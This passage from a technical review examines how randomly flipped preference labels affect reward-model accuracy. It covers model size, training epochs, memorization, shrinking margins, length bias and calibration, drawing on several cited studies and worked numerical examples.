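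Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) show in *WorldPM* how good features can make up for scarce labels. They trained Qwen2.5 models on about 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, using users' votes as preferences. They then fine-tuned them on human preference datasets of 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 examples. The earlier training on votes helped most when the human dataset was small. Flipping labels has much the same effect as shrinking the dataset, so training on votes first should also help a model tolerate flips. This supports the argument from features, but it is not strictly an argument for size, because a small model could be trained on the same votes.

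Larger reward models may tolerate fewer flipped labels because they can more easily memorize the wrong label of a particular pair without changing their scores elsewhere, and what they learn from it is useless or harmful on new pairs. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports a related pattern in reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, with some reference answers replaced by wrong ones. Models that reached their ceiling on the training problems sooner were generally less robust to wrong answers. Tolerance also varied with the model family and the subject. Qwen models coped with up to 70% wrong answers in mathematics and science, while Llama models, and Qwen models on graph problems, got worse at 50%. The comparison is only an analogy, because those rewards come from checking answers and not from a preference model.

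Larger reward models can tolerate either more or fewer flipped labels than smaller ones, depending on how many passes they make over the training data. Memorizing a label usually takes repeated exposure, so in a single pass a large model's better features should matter more than its greater capacity. Over many passes, it could use that capacity to memorize flipped labels and become less accurate.

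A larger model may also lose more accuracy to flipped labels, because its advantage comes from difficult pairs. Jian and colleagues trained their two Qwen3 baselines on identical data, and without flips the 14B model scored 3.6 points higher on RewardBench than the 8B model. Most of the difference came from Chat Hard and Reasoning, where the larger model led by 7.9 and 7.2 points. The two were almost level in Safety, and the larger model was a point behind in Chat. Close distinctions need the most labels, and in Afsharrad and colleagues' experiment Chat Hard accuracy declined from the lowest noise level onwards. The larger model could therefore lose more points to flips and still score higher, and the accuracy that remains matters more than the amount lost to a developer choosing between the two.

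How much accuracy a larger model can lose to flipped labels also depends on the test. *WorldPM* found that larger models improved more on questions with checkable answers, and that models of all sizes got better with more data at spotting answers with planted flaws. Results on tests of subjective preference did not clearly improve with scale. HH-RLHF mostly records subjective preferences, which is consistent with the gain of only four points between Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and seven billion parameters. Wu cautions that larger models may learn subtler surface cues that hide the damage from wrong labels.

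### Comparisons within one model family

Models from the same family have fewer differences besides size than DeBERTa and Gemma do. Pan and colleagues tested the widest range of sizes, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, on PKU-SafeRLHF with 20% of labels flipped. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the unflipped test labels that the predictions explain.

| Backbone | Ordinary training | Training that excludes suspect labels |
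|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.648 | 0.735 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.664 | 0.754 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.686 | 0.775 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.636 | 0.728 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.646 | 0.750 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.677 | 0.764 |

Larger backbones gave better predictions in both families. But Pan and colleagues did not report each size's results without flips, so the larger backbones may simply be better at the task. The right-hand column supports that explanation. If larger backbones were especially good at resisting flips, their lead should shrink when the training method removes many of the flipped labels. But the largest Qwen2.5 model leads the smallest by 0.038 with ordinary training and by 0.040 with suspect labels excluded. For Llama 2, the leads are 0.041 and 0.036.

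This experiment also tests only one of the two proposed effects of size. Its backbones were frozen, so the large models could provide better features but could not use their own parameters to memorize wrong labels.

Aouad and colleagues trained whole models and came closer to a controlled comparison. Their reward models started from Qwen3 base models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained all three on the same comparisons in the same order, in a single pass and at the same learning rate, which had beaten a lower rate in every pilot run. However, they used wrong labels only at the two smaller sizes, and those errors were not uniform flips. They also reported how the reward of the selected responses grows with the amount of data, not how accurately each model ranks pairs.

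A recent comparison with uniform label flips favours the larger model, but the two models come from different families. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, trained ordinary Bradley-Terry reward models from Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-1.7B. For each prompt, the reward model picked the best of 20 responses, and GPT-5 compared that choice with a default response. The table shows how often the reward model's choice won.

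| Base model | Training data | No flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | HH-RLHF, helpfulness | 80.0% | 78.3% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3 (1.7B) | HH-RLHF, helpfulness | 63.4% | 55.5% | 43.9% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | TL;DR | 79.4% | 76.4% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3 (1.7B) | TL;DR | 81.3% | 76.2% | 63.3% |

The TL;DR rows give the fairer comparison because the two models start within two points of each other. With 40% of labels flipped, the win rate fell by 10 points for the larger model and 18 for the smaller. But model family can matter as much as size. When Wang, Liu and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter models from both families on UltraFeedback without added flips, the Llama model won 68.9% of comparisons and the Qwen model only 54.3%. Each reward model also chose among responses from its own family's language model, so the win rates depend on those responses as well as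 on the quality of the scores.

### An experiment that would isolate size

A conclusive experiment would combine the controlled design of Aouad and colleagues with uniform flips and a direct measure of accuracy. Researchers would train every parameter of base models of at least four sizes from one family, including some above eight billion parameters. They would train each size on the same pairs in the same order, with the same labels flipped, at flip rates of 0, 20, 30 and 40%.

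The best learning rate may differ between model sizes, so using one value throughout could put the largest or smallest model at a disadvantage. Tuning it again at every flip rate would make it hard to separate tolerance of flipped labels from the effect of better tuning. A reasonable compromise is to choose the best learning rate for each size on unflipped labels, keep it for all flip rates, and repeat a few runs at half that learning rate to see whether the results change.

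HH-RLHF's 8,552 test pairs are just about enough to detect a plausible effect of model size. At 30% flips, Wu's DeBERTa models ranked about 20% of the test pairs differently from models trained without flips. With that much disagreement, the loss in accuracy measured from a single pair of runs has a standard error of about 0.5 points, and the difference between two sizes' losses has a standard error of about 0.7 points. DeBERTa seems to gain 1.7 points of accuracy per doubling of the data. A model that gains only 1.0 should lose 1.9 points less than DeBERTa at 30% flips, which is nearly three standard errors. Training with several seeds per size would also help avoid mistaking one erratic run for an effect of size, as could happen with Llama 2's result.

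If size matters, two additions to the experiment would show why. Each size could also be trained on a random 16% of the pairs with no labels flipped, which the effective-data formula treats as equivalent to the full dataset with 30% flipped. If a large model did much worse on the full dataset with flips than on the smaller one without them, the flipped labels would be harming it beyond the loss of information. Recording how often each model fits the flipped labels in its training data would show whether memorization was the cause.

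Training a large reward model on HH-RLHF should not take a prohibitive amount of compute. In *WorldPM*, a 72-billion-parameter model trained on 15 million pairs, and one pass through HH-RLHF would use 160,800 pairs, about 1% as many.

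## How training for several epochs changes the result

An epoch is one full pass through the training data. Wu's reward models trained for a single epoch, so they trained on each flipped label only once. Over several epochs, a model trains on the same wrong label repeatedly and can memorize it for that particular pair. Researchers have tracked this memorization epoch by epoch in image classifiers and other networks, but no published study appears to have done so for Bradley-Terry reward models at several flip rates. The evidence on later epochs comes from the loss function, one experiment with graded preferences and work outside reward modelling.

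### What changes after the first pass

In the first epoch, the model trains only on pairs it has not seen before, so each step on average also lowers the loss on new pairs with the same flip rate. When that rate is below 50%, the ranking that minimizes this loss is still the original one. From the second epoch on, the model trains on pairs it has already seen, and a step can lower the training loss by fitting details that matter only for those pairs.

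Suppose a model scores the better response 2 points higher in each of 100 similar pairs. Since σ(2) is 0.88, a correctly labelled pair widens that lead with a gradient weight of 0.12, while a flipped pair narrows it with a weight of 0.88. With 30% flips, the 70 correct pairs push the lead up with a total weight of about 8, and the 30 flipped pairs push it down with about 26. The lead therefore shrinks until it reaches 0.85, the ceiling that theory gives for this flip rate, where the weights are 0.30 and 0.70 and the two totals balance at 21.

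At that point, the average loss on the 100 pairs is 0.61, compared with 0.69 for a model that gives every response an even chance. The model can lower the loss further only by treating the flipped pairs differently from the others, and because the experimenter picked them at random, it has to fit them one at a time. A model that gave every recorded label a lead of 2, right or wrong, would have a training loss of 0.13.

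The training loss can therefore serve as a rough sign of memorization. On HH-RLHF, the existing label errors raise the loss floor at a 30% flip rate from 0.61 to 0.67, so a training loss well below 0.67 would suggest memorization. The sign is only rough because annotators' mistakes partly follow patterns that a model can learn without memorizing anything.

Correct and flipped pairs push scores in opposite directions, but these effects cancel only in features that many pairs share. Each pair also has details of its own, such as an odd name or turn of phrase, where nothing cancels the effect of a wrong label. In a single epoch, that effect adds a little random error to the scores of other texts, and over several epochs it builds up. If, for example, each visit moved a pair's own score difference by exactly its gradient weight, a flipped pair that started with the better response 0.85 ahead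 would have it 0.15 ahead after one visit and 0.39 behind after two. The model would then rank the two responses in the wrong order, matching the flipped label. In practice, the number of visits this takes depends on the learning rate and on how distinctive the pair is.

### Flips fixed before training and flips redrawn each epoch

A model can memorize a wrong label only if the label stays the same. Wu and most other experimenters flip labels once, before training, so the wrong labels stay the same in every epoch, as human annotators' mistakes do. An experimenter could instead draw new flips at the start of each epoch. With a flip rate of p, each pair would then have its original label in an average share 1 − p of the epochs. Over many epochs, the average loss on the pair would be the same as with a softened label, which gives the preferred response a probability of 1 − p instead of 1. Below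 a 50% flip rate, redrawn flips therefore limit how confident the model becomes about each pair, but in the long run they don't train it to reverse the original preference.

Redrawing the flips each epoch also exposes the model to the original label more often than the flipped one for most pairs. At a 30% flip rate, this is true of 84% of pairs after five epochs and 90% after nine. An experiment with redrawn flips would therefore understate the damage that permanent flips do over several epochs. A training script can redraw flips by accident if it flips labels while loading each batch. The two methods are identical in a single epoch, so the distinction doesn't affect Wu's results.

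### Why reward models often get only one epoch

Many developers stop after one epoch, even when they add no label flips, because a reward model's loss on test data can rise after the first epoch. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) credits this observation to Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2022).

Test loss can rise without accuracy falling. Suppose a model ranks 65% of test pairs correctly and the two scores in every pair differ by 0.5. Its average loss is 0.65. If further training multiplies all the scores by ten, the loss rises to 1.76 because the wrongly ranked pairs now have large score differences. The model still ranks every pair the same way, so its accuracy is unchanged. Rising test loss after the first epoch is therefore a reason to expect overconfidence, but only weaker evidence that accuracy drops.

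Zhu and colleagues attribute the problem to responses that are rarely compared. In their example, response 1 has a true reward of 1, and responses 2 and 3 have a reward of 0. The dataset compares 1 with 2 a thousand times and 1 with 3 only once. Response 1 wins that single comparison with a probability of 0.73. Whichever response wins, the training loss keeps falling as the winner's score rises further above the loser's, so complete training drives the gap towards infinity. If response 3 wins, which has a probability of 0.27, the gap grows in the wrong direction. They prove that for any dataset of more than 500 comparisons, there is a three-response problem in which the expected test loss ends up arbitrarily far above its best value at least 9% of the time.

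Flips make such an outcome more likely. At a flip rate of 30%, the chance that the single comparison records the wrong winner rises from 27% to 41%. HH-RLHF also has one comparison per prompt, but the example only partly describes training on it. The example gives each response its own score, while a neural reward model scores a response partly through features that the response shares with thousands of others. The example applies to the extent that the network can treat each response separately by memorizing it.

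Zhu and colleagues' remedy also softens labels, but it uses the model's predictions to do so. In every epoch, the algorithm first updates the model on the current labels and then updates the labels. They show that, in a simplified setting where every response has its own score, this method learns the true preference for pairs with enough comparisons and ignores pairs that are rarely compared.

A second epoch doesn't always do visible harm, as Duan and colleagues' two-epoch baselines showed.

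### Five epochs on graded preferences

The five-epoch HelpSteer2 test by Afsharrad and colleagues, which replaces labels at random, is the closest experiment to the missing one. Each label is one of seven grades, from −3 (the first response is much worse) to 3 (it is much better), with 0 for a tie. A random grade therefore reverses the preference three times in seven, keeps its direction three times in seven and turns it into a tie once in seven. Counting each tie as half a reversal gives the equivalent flip rates used earlier.

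| Labels replaced | Preferences reversed | Turned into ties | RewardBench average | RM-Bench average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 21.4% | 7.1% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 32.1% | 10.7% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 42.9% | 14.3% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

On RM-Bench, a second benchmark for reward models, accuracy does not fall at the first noise level, and it falls less than on RewardBench at the next two. Heavy memorization would cause a sharp drop at low noise levels, but neither benchmark shows one.

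These figures may not fully apply to Bradley-Terry models because the loss function is different. Afsharrad and colleagues' model learns six cut-offs that divide the score difference into seven grades, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the recorded grade. The cut-offs can shift during training to fit noisier labels, but a Bradley-Terry model has no comparable parameters.

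The choice of checkpoint may also hide an effect of later epochs. As a general rule, Afsharrad and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on validation pairs, and the validation labels in the noise experiment were unaltered. If they applied the rule there too, each score in the table comes from the best point in its run, and any later decline would not appear in the results. A developer with noisy data would have no unaltered labels for choosing a checkpoint. All the runs also used the same random seed.

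Their training curves tell us more about memorization. When random grades replaced all the labels, the model's fit to its own training data barely improved over five epochs, so it memorized very little. But those five epochs amounted to only roughly 680 small steps, with batches of 64 and a learning rate of 0.000001. Wu's models took about five times as many steps in one epoch, at a learning rate 10 to 20 times higher, so the number of epochs alone is a poor guide to how much a model can memorize.

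With unaltered labels, the same kind of model predicted the exact grade for 60% of training pairs but only 30% of test pairs. This wide gap suggests that the model fit particular training pairs, even though it could not fit purely random grades.

Afsharrad and colleagues also trained an ordinary Bradley-Terry model on the unaltered data, and its mistakes were far more confident than the ordinal model's. It ranked 433 RewardBench pairs wrongly, by an average of 3.8 points and sometimes by as much as 20. The ordinal model ranked 282 wrongly, by an average of 0.5 points and never by more than about 2.5. By the earlier formula for the margin ceiling, a lead of 20 would be justified only if about two labels in a billion were wrong. Repeated epochs may have caused some of this overconfidence, but we can't tell how much without a one-epoch model for comparison.

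### When other networks memorize wrong labels

The most detailed epoch-by-epoch results come from an experiment on handwritten digits. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) replaced a share of the labels on MNIST's 60,000 training images with wrong digits and left those labels unchanged for 200 epochs. They trained a small network ten times at each noise level and tested it on correctly labelled images after every epoch.

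| Wrong labels | Best test accuracy | Epoch of best accuracy | Epoch when half the wrong labels were memorized | Test accuracy after 200 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 97.3% | 5.6 | 18.2 | 85.5% |
| 40% | 96.5% | 4.9 | 20.1 | 65.9% |
| 60% | 94.8% | 4.1 | 20.9 | 43.0% |
| 80% | 86.3% | 3.1 | 23.2 | 20.0% |

Accuracy peaked between epochs 3 and 6, and the network did not memorize a tenth of the wrong labels until around epoch 10 to 12. At epoch 5, with 40% of labels wrong, it predicted the true digit for 96% of the mislabelled training images. By the end of training, it reproduced 96–98% of the wrong labels. Most of the loss in accuracy came after the peak. With 40% of labels wrong, the loss was about two points at the network's best epoch and 33 points by epoch 200.

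The network chose among ten digits, so these noise levels are not equivalent to flip rates for preference pairs. Baygorrea and Gomes also tested noise that is closer to a flipped preference, in which every wrong label is the next digit up. After correcting for chance matches, they found that the network had memorized half of the wrong labels by epoch 17 to 19 at noise rates of 10% to 40%.

The final accuracies are close to the share of correct labels in the training set, as they would be if each test image were given the label of a similar training image. If a reward model ended up in the same state, flips at rate p would multiply its above-chance accuracy by (1 − 2p). At a 30% flip rate, Wu's DeBERTa would then keep 40% of its above-chance accuracy instead of the 74% it kept after one epoch, and its accuracy would be about 57% instead of 63%. This estimate extrapolates from digits to text,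 and a reward model trained for a few epochs may never come near that state. Continuing Wu's runs for ten epochs and testing after each one would measure the effect directly.

A fine-tuned language model is a better stand-in for a reward model than a digit classifier is. In *NOISEBENCH*, Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2024) trained one for 100 epochs to find the names of people, places and organizations in news text. When the training labels contained simulated errors, the model at first agreed more with the correct labels than with the noisy ones it was training on. It fitted the errors much later, and had fitted nearly all of them by the end. This is the same order as on MNIST, even though this model started with pretrained features.

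Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found the opposite order. They trained two-layer networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, with some of the training answers replaced by wrong ones. Early in training, the networks fitted the wrong answers sooner than the right ones. The same happened with four optimizers and with a three-layer network on MNIST. They suggest that a wrong label can produce a larger gradient per example than a correct one, as in the preference example, where the wrong label has a weight of 0.70 and the correct one 0.30.

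Part of the conflict comes from counting in epochs. Liu and Lu used the whole training set for every update, so their first 200 epochs contain 200 updates. Baygorrea and Gomes used batches of 256 images, so their first epoch alone contains 235. But the number of updates doesn't explain why the order differs, because after that first epoch their digit network matched hardly more of the wrong labels than it would have by chance. Batch size is the most obvious remaining difference, and reward models train on small batches. They also start from pretrained features that make the shared pattern quick to learn. Both points suggest that a reward model would fit uniform flips late, but nobody has measured this.

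A network's earlier training affects how easily it memorizes wrong labels. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization*, Forouzesh, Sedghi and Thiran (2022) further trained two image classifiers with the same architecture on a single picture of a deer labeled "cat". The classifier with a test accuracy of 95% took 99 steps to learn the wrong label. The other, which had been trained on data with 50% label noise and had a test accuracy of 58%, needed only two steps. They also prove that, for a simple two-layer network, more label noise in the earlier training makes random labels easier to fit afterwards. If reward models behave the same way, a higher flip rate would harm them both by adding wrong labels and by making each one easier to memorize.

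### Model size and memorization

Larger networks memorized faster in Liu and Lu's experiments, which supports the concern that a large reward model could fit flipped labels. However, when Liu and Lu varied the width from 17 to 4,097 neurons, test accuracy was lowest around the size at which a network could only just fit every training label. Beyond that size, networks fitted all the wrong labels but became more accurate on new problems as they got wider. Stronger weight decay, which penalizes large parameters, moved the point of lowest accuracy to larger sizes.

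These networks learned the correct rule for addition while also memorizing the wrong labels. Liu and Lu broke each neuron's weights into waves of different frequencies and kept only the strongest wave. Even after training with 80% wrong labels, the simplified network solved new problems almost perfectly. The full network did not, because fitting the wrong labels had distorted its answers.

Human preferences do not follow an exact rule as addition does, so a large reward model may have no equally clean pattern to rely on. Still, the addition result weakens any simple argument that larger models must tolerate flipped labels less well over many epochs. Memorizing a flipped pair lowers held-out accuracy only if it also changes the scores of other pairs, and a larger network may be better able to memorize the pair without changing those scores.

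*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) offers a way to measure this directly in reward models. The study trained models on different subsets of real preference data, and each pair appeared in 20 of the subsets. A pair's memorization score is the probability models gave its recorded label when the pair was in their training data, minus the probability when it was not. If models gave a flipped label a probability of 0.55 with the pair in training and 0.30 without it, the score would be 0.25. The scores correlated strongly across model sizes, so small and large models tend to memorize the same pairs, though not necessarily to the same degree. The labels came from the users who had held the conversations, but applying the same measure to deliberately flipped pairs would separate memorization from the loss of information.

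### Choosing when to stop

If accuracy peaks before memorization begins, a developer can avoid most of the damage by stopping training at the peak. Noisy validation labels make the peak harder to find because uniform flips make the decline after it look smaller, though they do not move the peak itself. At a 30% flip rate, a developer with several thousand validation pairs can still detect a real decline of 3 points.

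Stopping when the training loss levels off works badly, because the loss keeps falling while the network memorizes. In Baygorrea and Gomes's experiments, test accuracy was between 12 and 66 points lower after running to the final epoch or stopping at a plateau in the loss than at the best epoch.

Forouzesh and colleagues propose a test that needs no correct labels. During training, they give a small batch of examples random labels and train a copy of the model on the batch for one step. If the loss on the random labels drops sharply, the model is prone to memorizing. Averaged over training, this measure correlated at 0.88 with how many wrong training labels the networks had fitted. Networks selected by this measure and their training accuracy averaged 76% test accuracy, close to the 78% for networks selected using the true labels. For a reward model, the equivalent would be a batch of pairs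 with preferences assigned by coin toss.

Stopping early helps much less against human errors than against random flips. Merdjanovska and colleagues found that their language model began to fit real annotation errors from the first epochs, with no early period in which it favoured the correct labels. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) found that image classifiers memorized human labelling errors more easily than artificial ones that mixed up the same classes equally often. When Merdjanovska and colleagues picked the best epoch using correctly labelled test data, the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose only from 77.2 to 77.8. Training only on sentences without errors raised it to 86.0. HH-RLHF with added flips contains both kinds of mistake, so stopping after one epoch may keep a reward model from memorizing the flips but do little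 about the quarter of labels that were already wrong.

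## What flipped labels change when accuracy barely moves

With 30% of the training labels flipped, Wu's DeBERTa models lost 4.5 points of held-out accuracy in a single epoch. They also lost more than half of their average reward margin and ranked a fifth of the test pairs differently from models trained without flips. Accuracy barely reflects either change because, as formally defined in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), it depends only on the sign of the margin.

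### Ten invented test pairs

The table shows made-up reward margins for ten test pairs. A positive margin means that the model ranks the pair correctly.

| Pair | Margin without flips | Margin after training with flips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 7 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| 8 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| 9 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
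| 10 | −1.5 | −0.4 |
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.22 |

Both models rank seven of the ten pairs correctly, so accuracy is 70% with or without flips. But flips reduce the mean margin by 69%. The model trained without flips has a margin above 1 on five pairs, four that it ranks correctly and one that it doesn't, while the model trained with flips has no margins above 1. The models also rank pairs 7 and 8 differently, but each gets one of them right, so accuracy stays the same.

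Multiplying every margin by the same positive factor would not change any signs. But flips also make the scores less precise, which changes some signs, starting with the pairs whose margins are closest to zero.

### How Wu measures the shrinking margin

The S-shaped curve that Wu fits to the mean margins to find the ED50 is

m(s) = m₀ / (1 + e^(k(s − s₅₀))).

Here s is the flip rate, m₀ is the mean margin observed without flips, and k sets how steeply the curve falls. When s equals s₅₀, the exponent is zero and the margin is m₀/2, so s₅₀ is the ED50. Wu fixes m₀ and fits k and s₅₀.

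The curve is used for convenience and doesn't quite match the theory. It falls slowly at first when the ED50 is well above zero, whereas the best margin for a clear-cut pair falls fastest at the start. It also never passes exactly through m₀ at a flip rate of zero. The mismatch matters little for DeBERTa, whose ED50 of 16.3% lies between measurements at 10% and 20%. Gemma's ED50 of 32.6% lies between 30% and 50%, where Wu took no measurements, so this estimate depends more on the assumed shape of the curve. This may partly explain why Gemma's estimates vary more between seeds.

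Wu also reports a paired effect size, which is the average fall in a pair's margin divided by the standard deviation of those falls. It is 0.36 at 10% flips, 0.42 at 20%, 0.44 at 30% and 0.45 at 50%. Wu calls the 0.36 a medium effect, but the measure mostly reflects how consistent the falls are across pairs, not how large they are. If flips shrank every margin by 1%, the effect size would be the same as if they shrank every margin by 90%, because the average fall and its standard deviation would scale together.

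When 50% of labels are flipped, margins are close to zero, so each margin has fallen by nearly its full original value. The original margins must therefore average about 0.45 standard deviations above zero. If they were normally distributed, 67% of them would be positive, which agrees with the earlier estimate of 67.4% for DeBERTa's accuracy without flips. The agreement is partly luck, because the actual distribution is skewed to the right.

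### Confident predictions disappear

The share of test predictions that were both correct and highly confident fell from 39.0% without flips to almost zero with 50% flips. Wu found no matching rise in confident errors, and concludes that the model becomes less confident overall instead of learning a reversed preference.

The first result was bound to happen at a 50% flip rate, where the best margin is zero for every pair. The absence of confident errors is better evidence, because a model that had memorized many wrong labels, and scored new text less accurately as a result, could be confidently wrong on some test pairs. Wu's models had only one epoch to memorize labels, so this result may not hold for longer training.

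Shen and colleagues saw the same loss of confidence in models of every size they trained. As the flip rate rose, the predicted probability that the preferred response would win moved towards 0.5. On RewardBench, models trained on different datasets started with different levels of confidence, but these differences disappeared as more labels were flipped. Shen and colleagues use this to argue that accuracy holds up because flips make predictions less certain without reversing them.

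### Many changed rankings, few lost points

Some predictions do reverse. Wu compared each model trained on flipped labels with a model trained without flips and counted the test pairs they ranked differently. The two models disagreed on 11.3% of pairs when 10% of the training labels were flipped, 20.4% at 30% and 43.7% at 50%. The paper calls this disagreement rate the "preference flip rate", which is easy to confuse with the share of flipped training labels.

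Accuracy dropped by only 0.9 points, although the two models disagreed on 11.3% of pairs, because the model trained on flipped labels gained almost as many correct answers as it lost. When two models disagree about a pair, exactly one of them is right. The disagreement rate is therefore the sum of the losses and gains, and the drop in accuracy is the difference between them. This means the model lost 6.1% of pairs and gained 5.2%.

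| Flip rate | Ranked differently | Right before, wrong after | Wrong before, right after | Accuracy drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.3% | 6.1% | 5.2% | 0.9 |
| 30% | 20.4% | 12.5% | 8.0% | 4.5 |
| 50% | 43.7% | 30.6% | 13.2% | 17.4 |

With 10% of labels flipped, the original model had correctly ranked only 54% of the pairs whose ranking changed. These were mostly close calls that it ranked little better than chance, so reversing them barely changed accuracy. With 30% flipped, it had correctly ranked 61% of the changed pairs. With 50% flipped, the figure was 70%, slightly above its accuracy on the whole test set, so the flips were now reversing rankings that were at least as reliable as its average.

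It is unclear how much of the 11.3%, if any, is due to flips, because Wu does not report how often two models trained without flips disagree. Such models do disagree. In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and compared their margins on RewardBench. On a reward scale from 1 to 20, the median variance of a pair's margin across the ten models was 1.38 in the Chat category (a standard deviation of about 1.2) but only 0.01 in Reasoning.

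Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) did this on a larger scale in *Helping or Herding?*, training 25 reward models for each task and model size. They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model from different random seeds and fine-tuned each copy five times, all on unflipped labels. The standard deviation of accuracy on the Anthropic helpfulness data was only 0.4 to 0.7 points. Yet when two models with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 new responses, they ranked different ones first more than half the time. Picking one of 16 is a harder test of agreement than ranking two, and Wu's models all started from the same pretrained weights, so Wu's unflipped models probably disagree much less with each other. That disagreement could still account for a good part of the 11.3%. The rise to 20.4% and 43.7% is harder to attribute to random seeds alone, although flips also make the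 runs more erratic.

Two unrelated rankings would disagree on 50% of pairs. The models trained with 50% flips learned nothing about annotators' preferences, yet they disagreed with the original model on only 43.7% of pairs, with a spread of 1.5 points. They must therefore share some bias with the original model that did not come from the random labels. A bias toward long responses is an obvious candidate.

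### Response length and reward

Reward models favour long responses even when nobody flips labels. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) found that reward scores were strongly correlated with length and traced much of the apparent benefit of RLHF to longer answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) still found length bias when it tested five high-quality reward models.

Wu tested whether flips strengthen this bias, using the 17,104 responses in the HH-RLHF test pairs. In the main text, Wu reports that the correlation between length and score rises from 0.16 without flips to 0.39 with 50% flips. These numbers are not comparable because the first is a Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, while the second is a Spearman correlation, which compares only rank order.

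| Flip rate | Pearson correlation of length and score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.22 |
| 20% | 0.22 |
| 30% | 0.29 |
| 50% | 0.15 |

The Pearson correlation between score and response length nearly doubles by 30% flips, then returns to its starting value at 50%. The Spearman correlation is highest at 50% flips, at 0.39, but Wu plots its starting value without printing the number, so the size of the increase is uncertain. Wu attributes the low Pearson correlation at 50% to scores shrinking towards zero. Shrinkage alone can't explain it, because dividing every score by ten leaves a Pearson correlation unchanged. The relationship must also have become less linear, which could happen if a few unusual responses still had extreme scores while the rest bunched together.

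Wu describes a model trained on pure noise as producing "scores ordered by length, not random scores". The Spearman correlation of 0.39 between length and score is weaker than this description suggests. If lengths and scores were jointly normal, the longer of two randomly chosen responses would score higher about 63% of the time.

Uniform flips are unrelated to length, so they can't teach a model to prefer long answers. They weaken what the model learns about quality, which gives a preference for length from another source more influence on the reward. That preference could come from the pretrained backbone or, if every seed used the same draw of flips, from chance in which labels were flipped.

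Most margins shrink without changing sign, and this explains the stable accuracy more simply than a growing reliance on surface features like length, which Wu suggests is part of the reason. The results at 50% flips count against Wu's suggestion, because the rank correlation with length is strongest there and accuracy is at chance. If preferring longer responses were a good way to match the annotators, those models would have scored above 50%. Length may still help on some kinds of prompt.

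### Better calibration without better ranking

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, responses that it gives a 70% chance of winning should win 70% of the time. Expected calibration error measures how far a model is from this. To calculate it, researchers sort predictions into bins by probability, find the gap in each bin between the average prediction and the actual share of wins, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. *RewardUQ* (2026) uses the same measure for reward models and notes that it penalizes probabilities that are too low as well as too high.

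If the researcher always records the probability that the preferred response wins, the recorded outcome is always a win, and even a perfectly calibrated prediction of 70% looks like an error. Shen and colleagues avoid this by entering each pair twice, once in each order, and marking the outcome 1 when the preferred response comes first and 0 when it comes second.

After training on UltraFeedback, Llama 2 chat had a calibration error of 0.183 on RewardBench. Flipping 30% of the training labels lowered the error to 0.086.

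For example, suppose a reward model assigns 95% probability to the response it scores higher in each of 100 pairs, and is right in 75 of them. Its calibration error is 0.20. After training with flipped labels, it assigns only 80% and is right in 73, so its calibration error falls to 0.07 even though it ranks two more pairs wrongly. The original model was overconfident, and the flips happened to lower its probabilities. Dividing all of the original model's scores by a suitable constant would have lowered the calibration error as much without reducing accuracy.

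Calibration may stop improving as more labels are flipped. At a 30% flip rate, the margin ceiling corresponds to a probability of 70%. A model that stayed under that ceiling and ranked 90% of easy pairs correctly would have a calibration error of at least 0.20, this time from too little confidence. Near a 50% flip rate, the error should fall again because accuracy drops toward the model's low confidence. Shen and colleagues point out that a trivial predictor can reach zero calibration error by always predicting the average outcome, which is 0.5 when each pair appears in both orders.

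They recommend that papers introducing preference datasets report the calibration error of the resulting reward model. A low error alone could mean careful labelling or very noisy labelling, and reporting accuracy as well would let readers tell which.

### Detecting flips by comparing models

A developer with only one reward model can't detect the 0.9-point drop in accuracy when 10% of labels are flipped, and the model's rewards don't reveal it either. When Wu used reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses, the highest score rose with the number of responses at every flip rate, including 50%, because the maximum of a sample rises as the sample grows.

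Comparing the model with a second one trained on data known to be unflipped can reveal small drops in accuracy. McNemar's test uses only the test pairs that exactly one of the two models ranks correctly. At 10% flips, by the earlier calculation, only the unflipped model is right on about 522 of the 8,552 test pairs, and only the other is right on about 445. If the models were equally good, the difference between those counts would have a standard deviation of about 31, the square root of their sum. The calculated difference is 77, or 2.5 standard deviations. A drop of 0.7 percentage points would be significant at the usual 5% level, about half the drop needed if each model had a separate test set of the same size.

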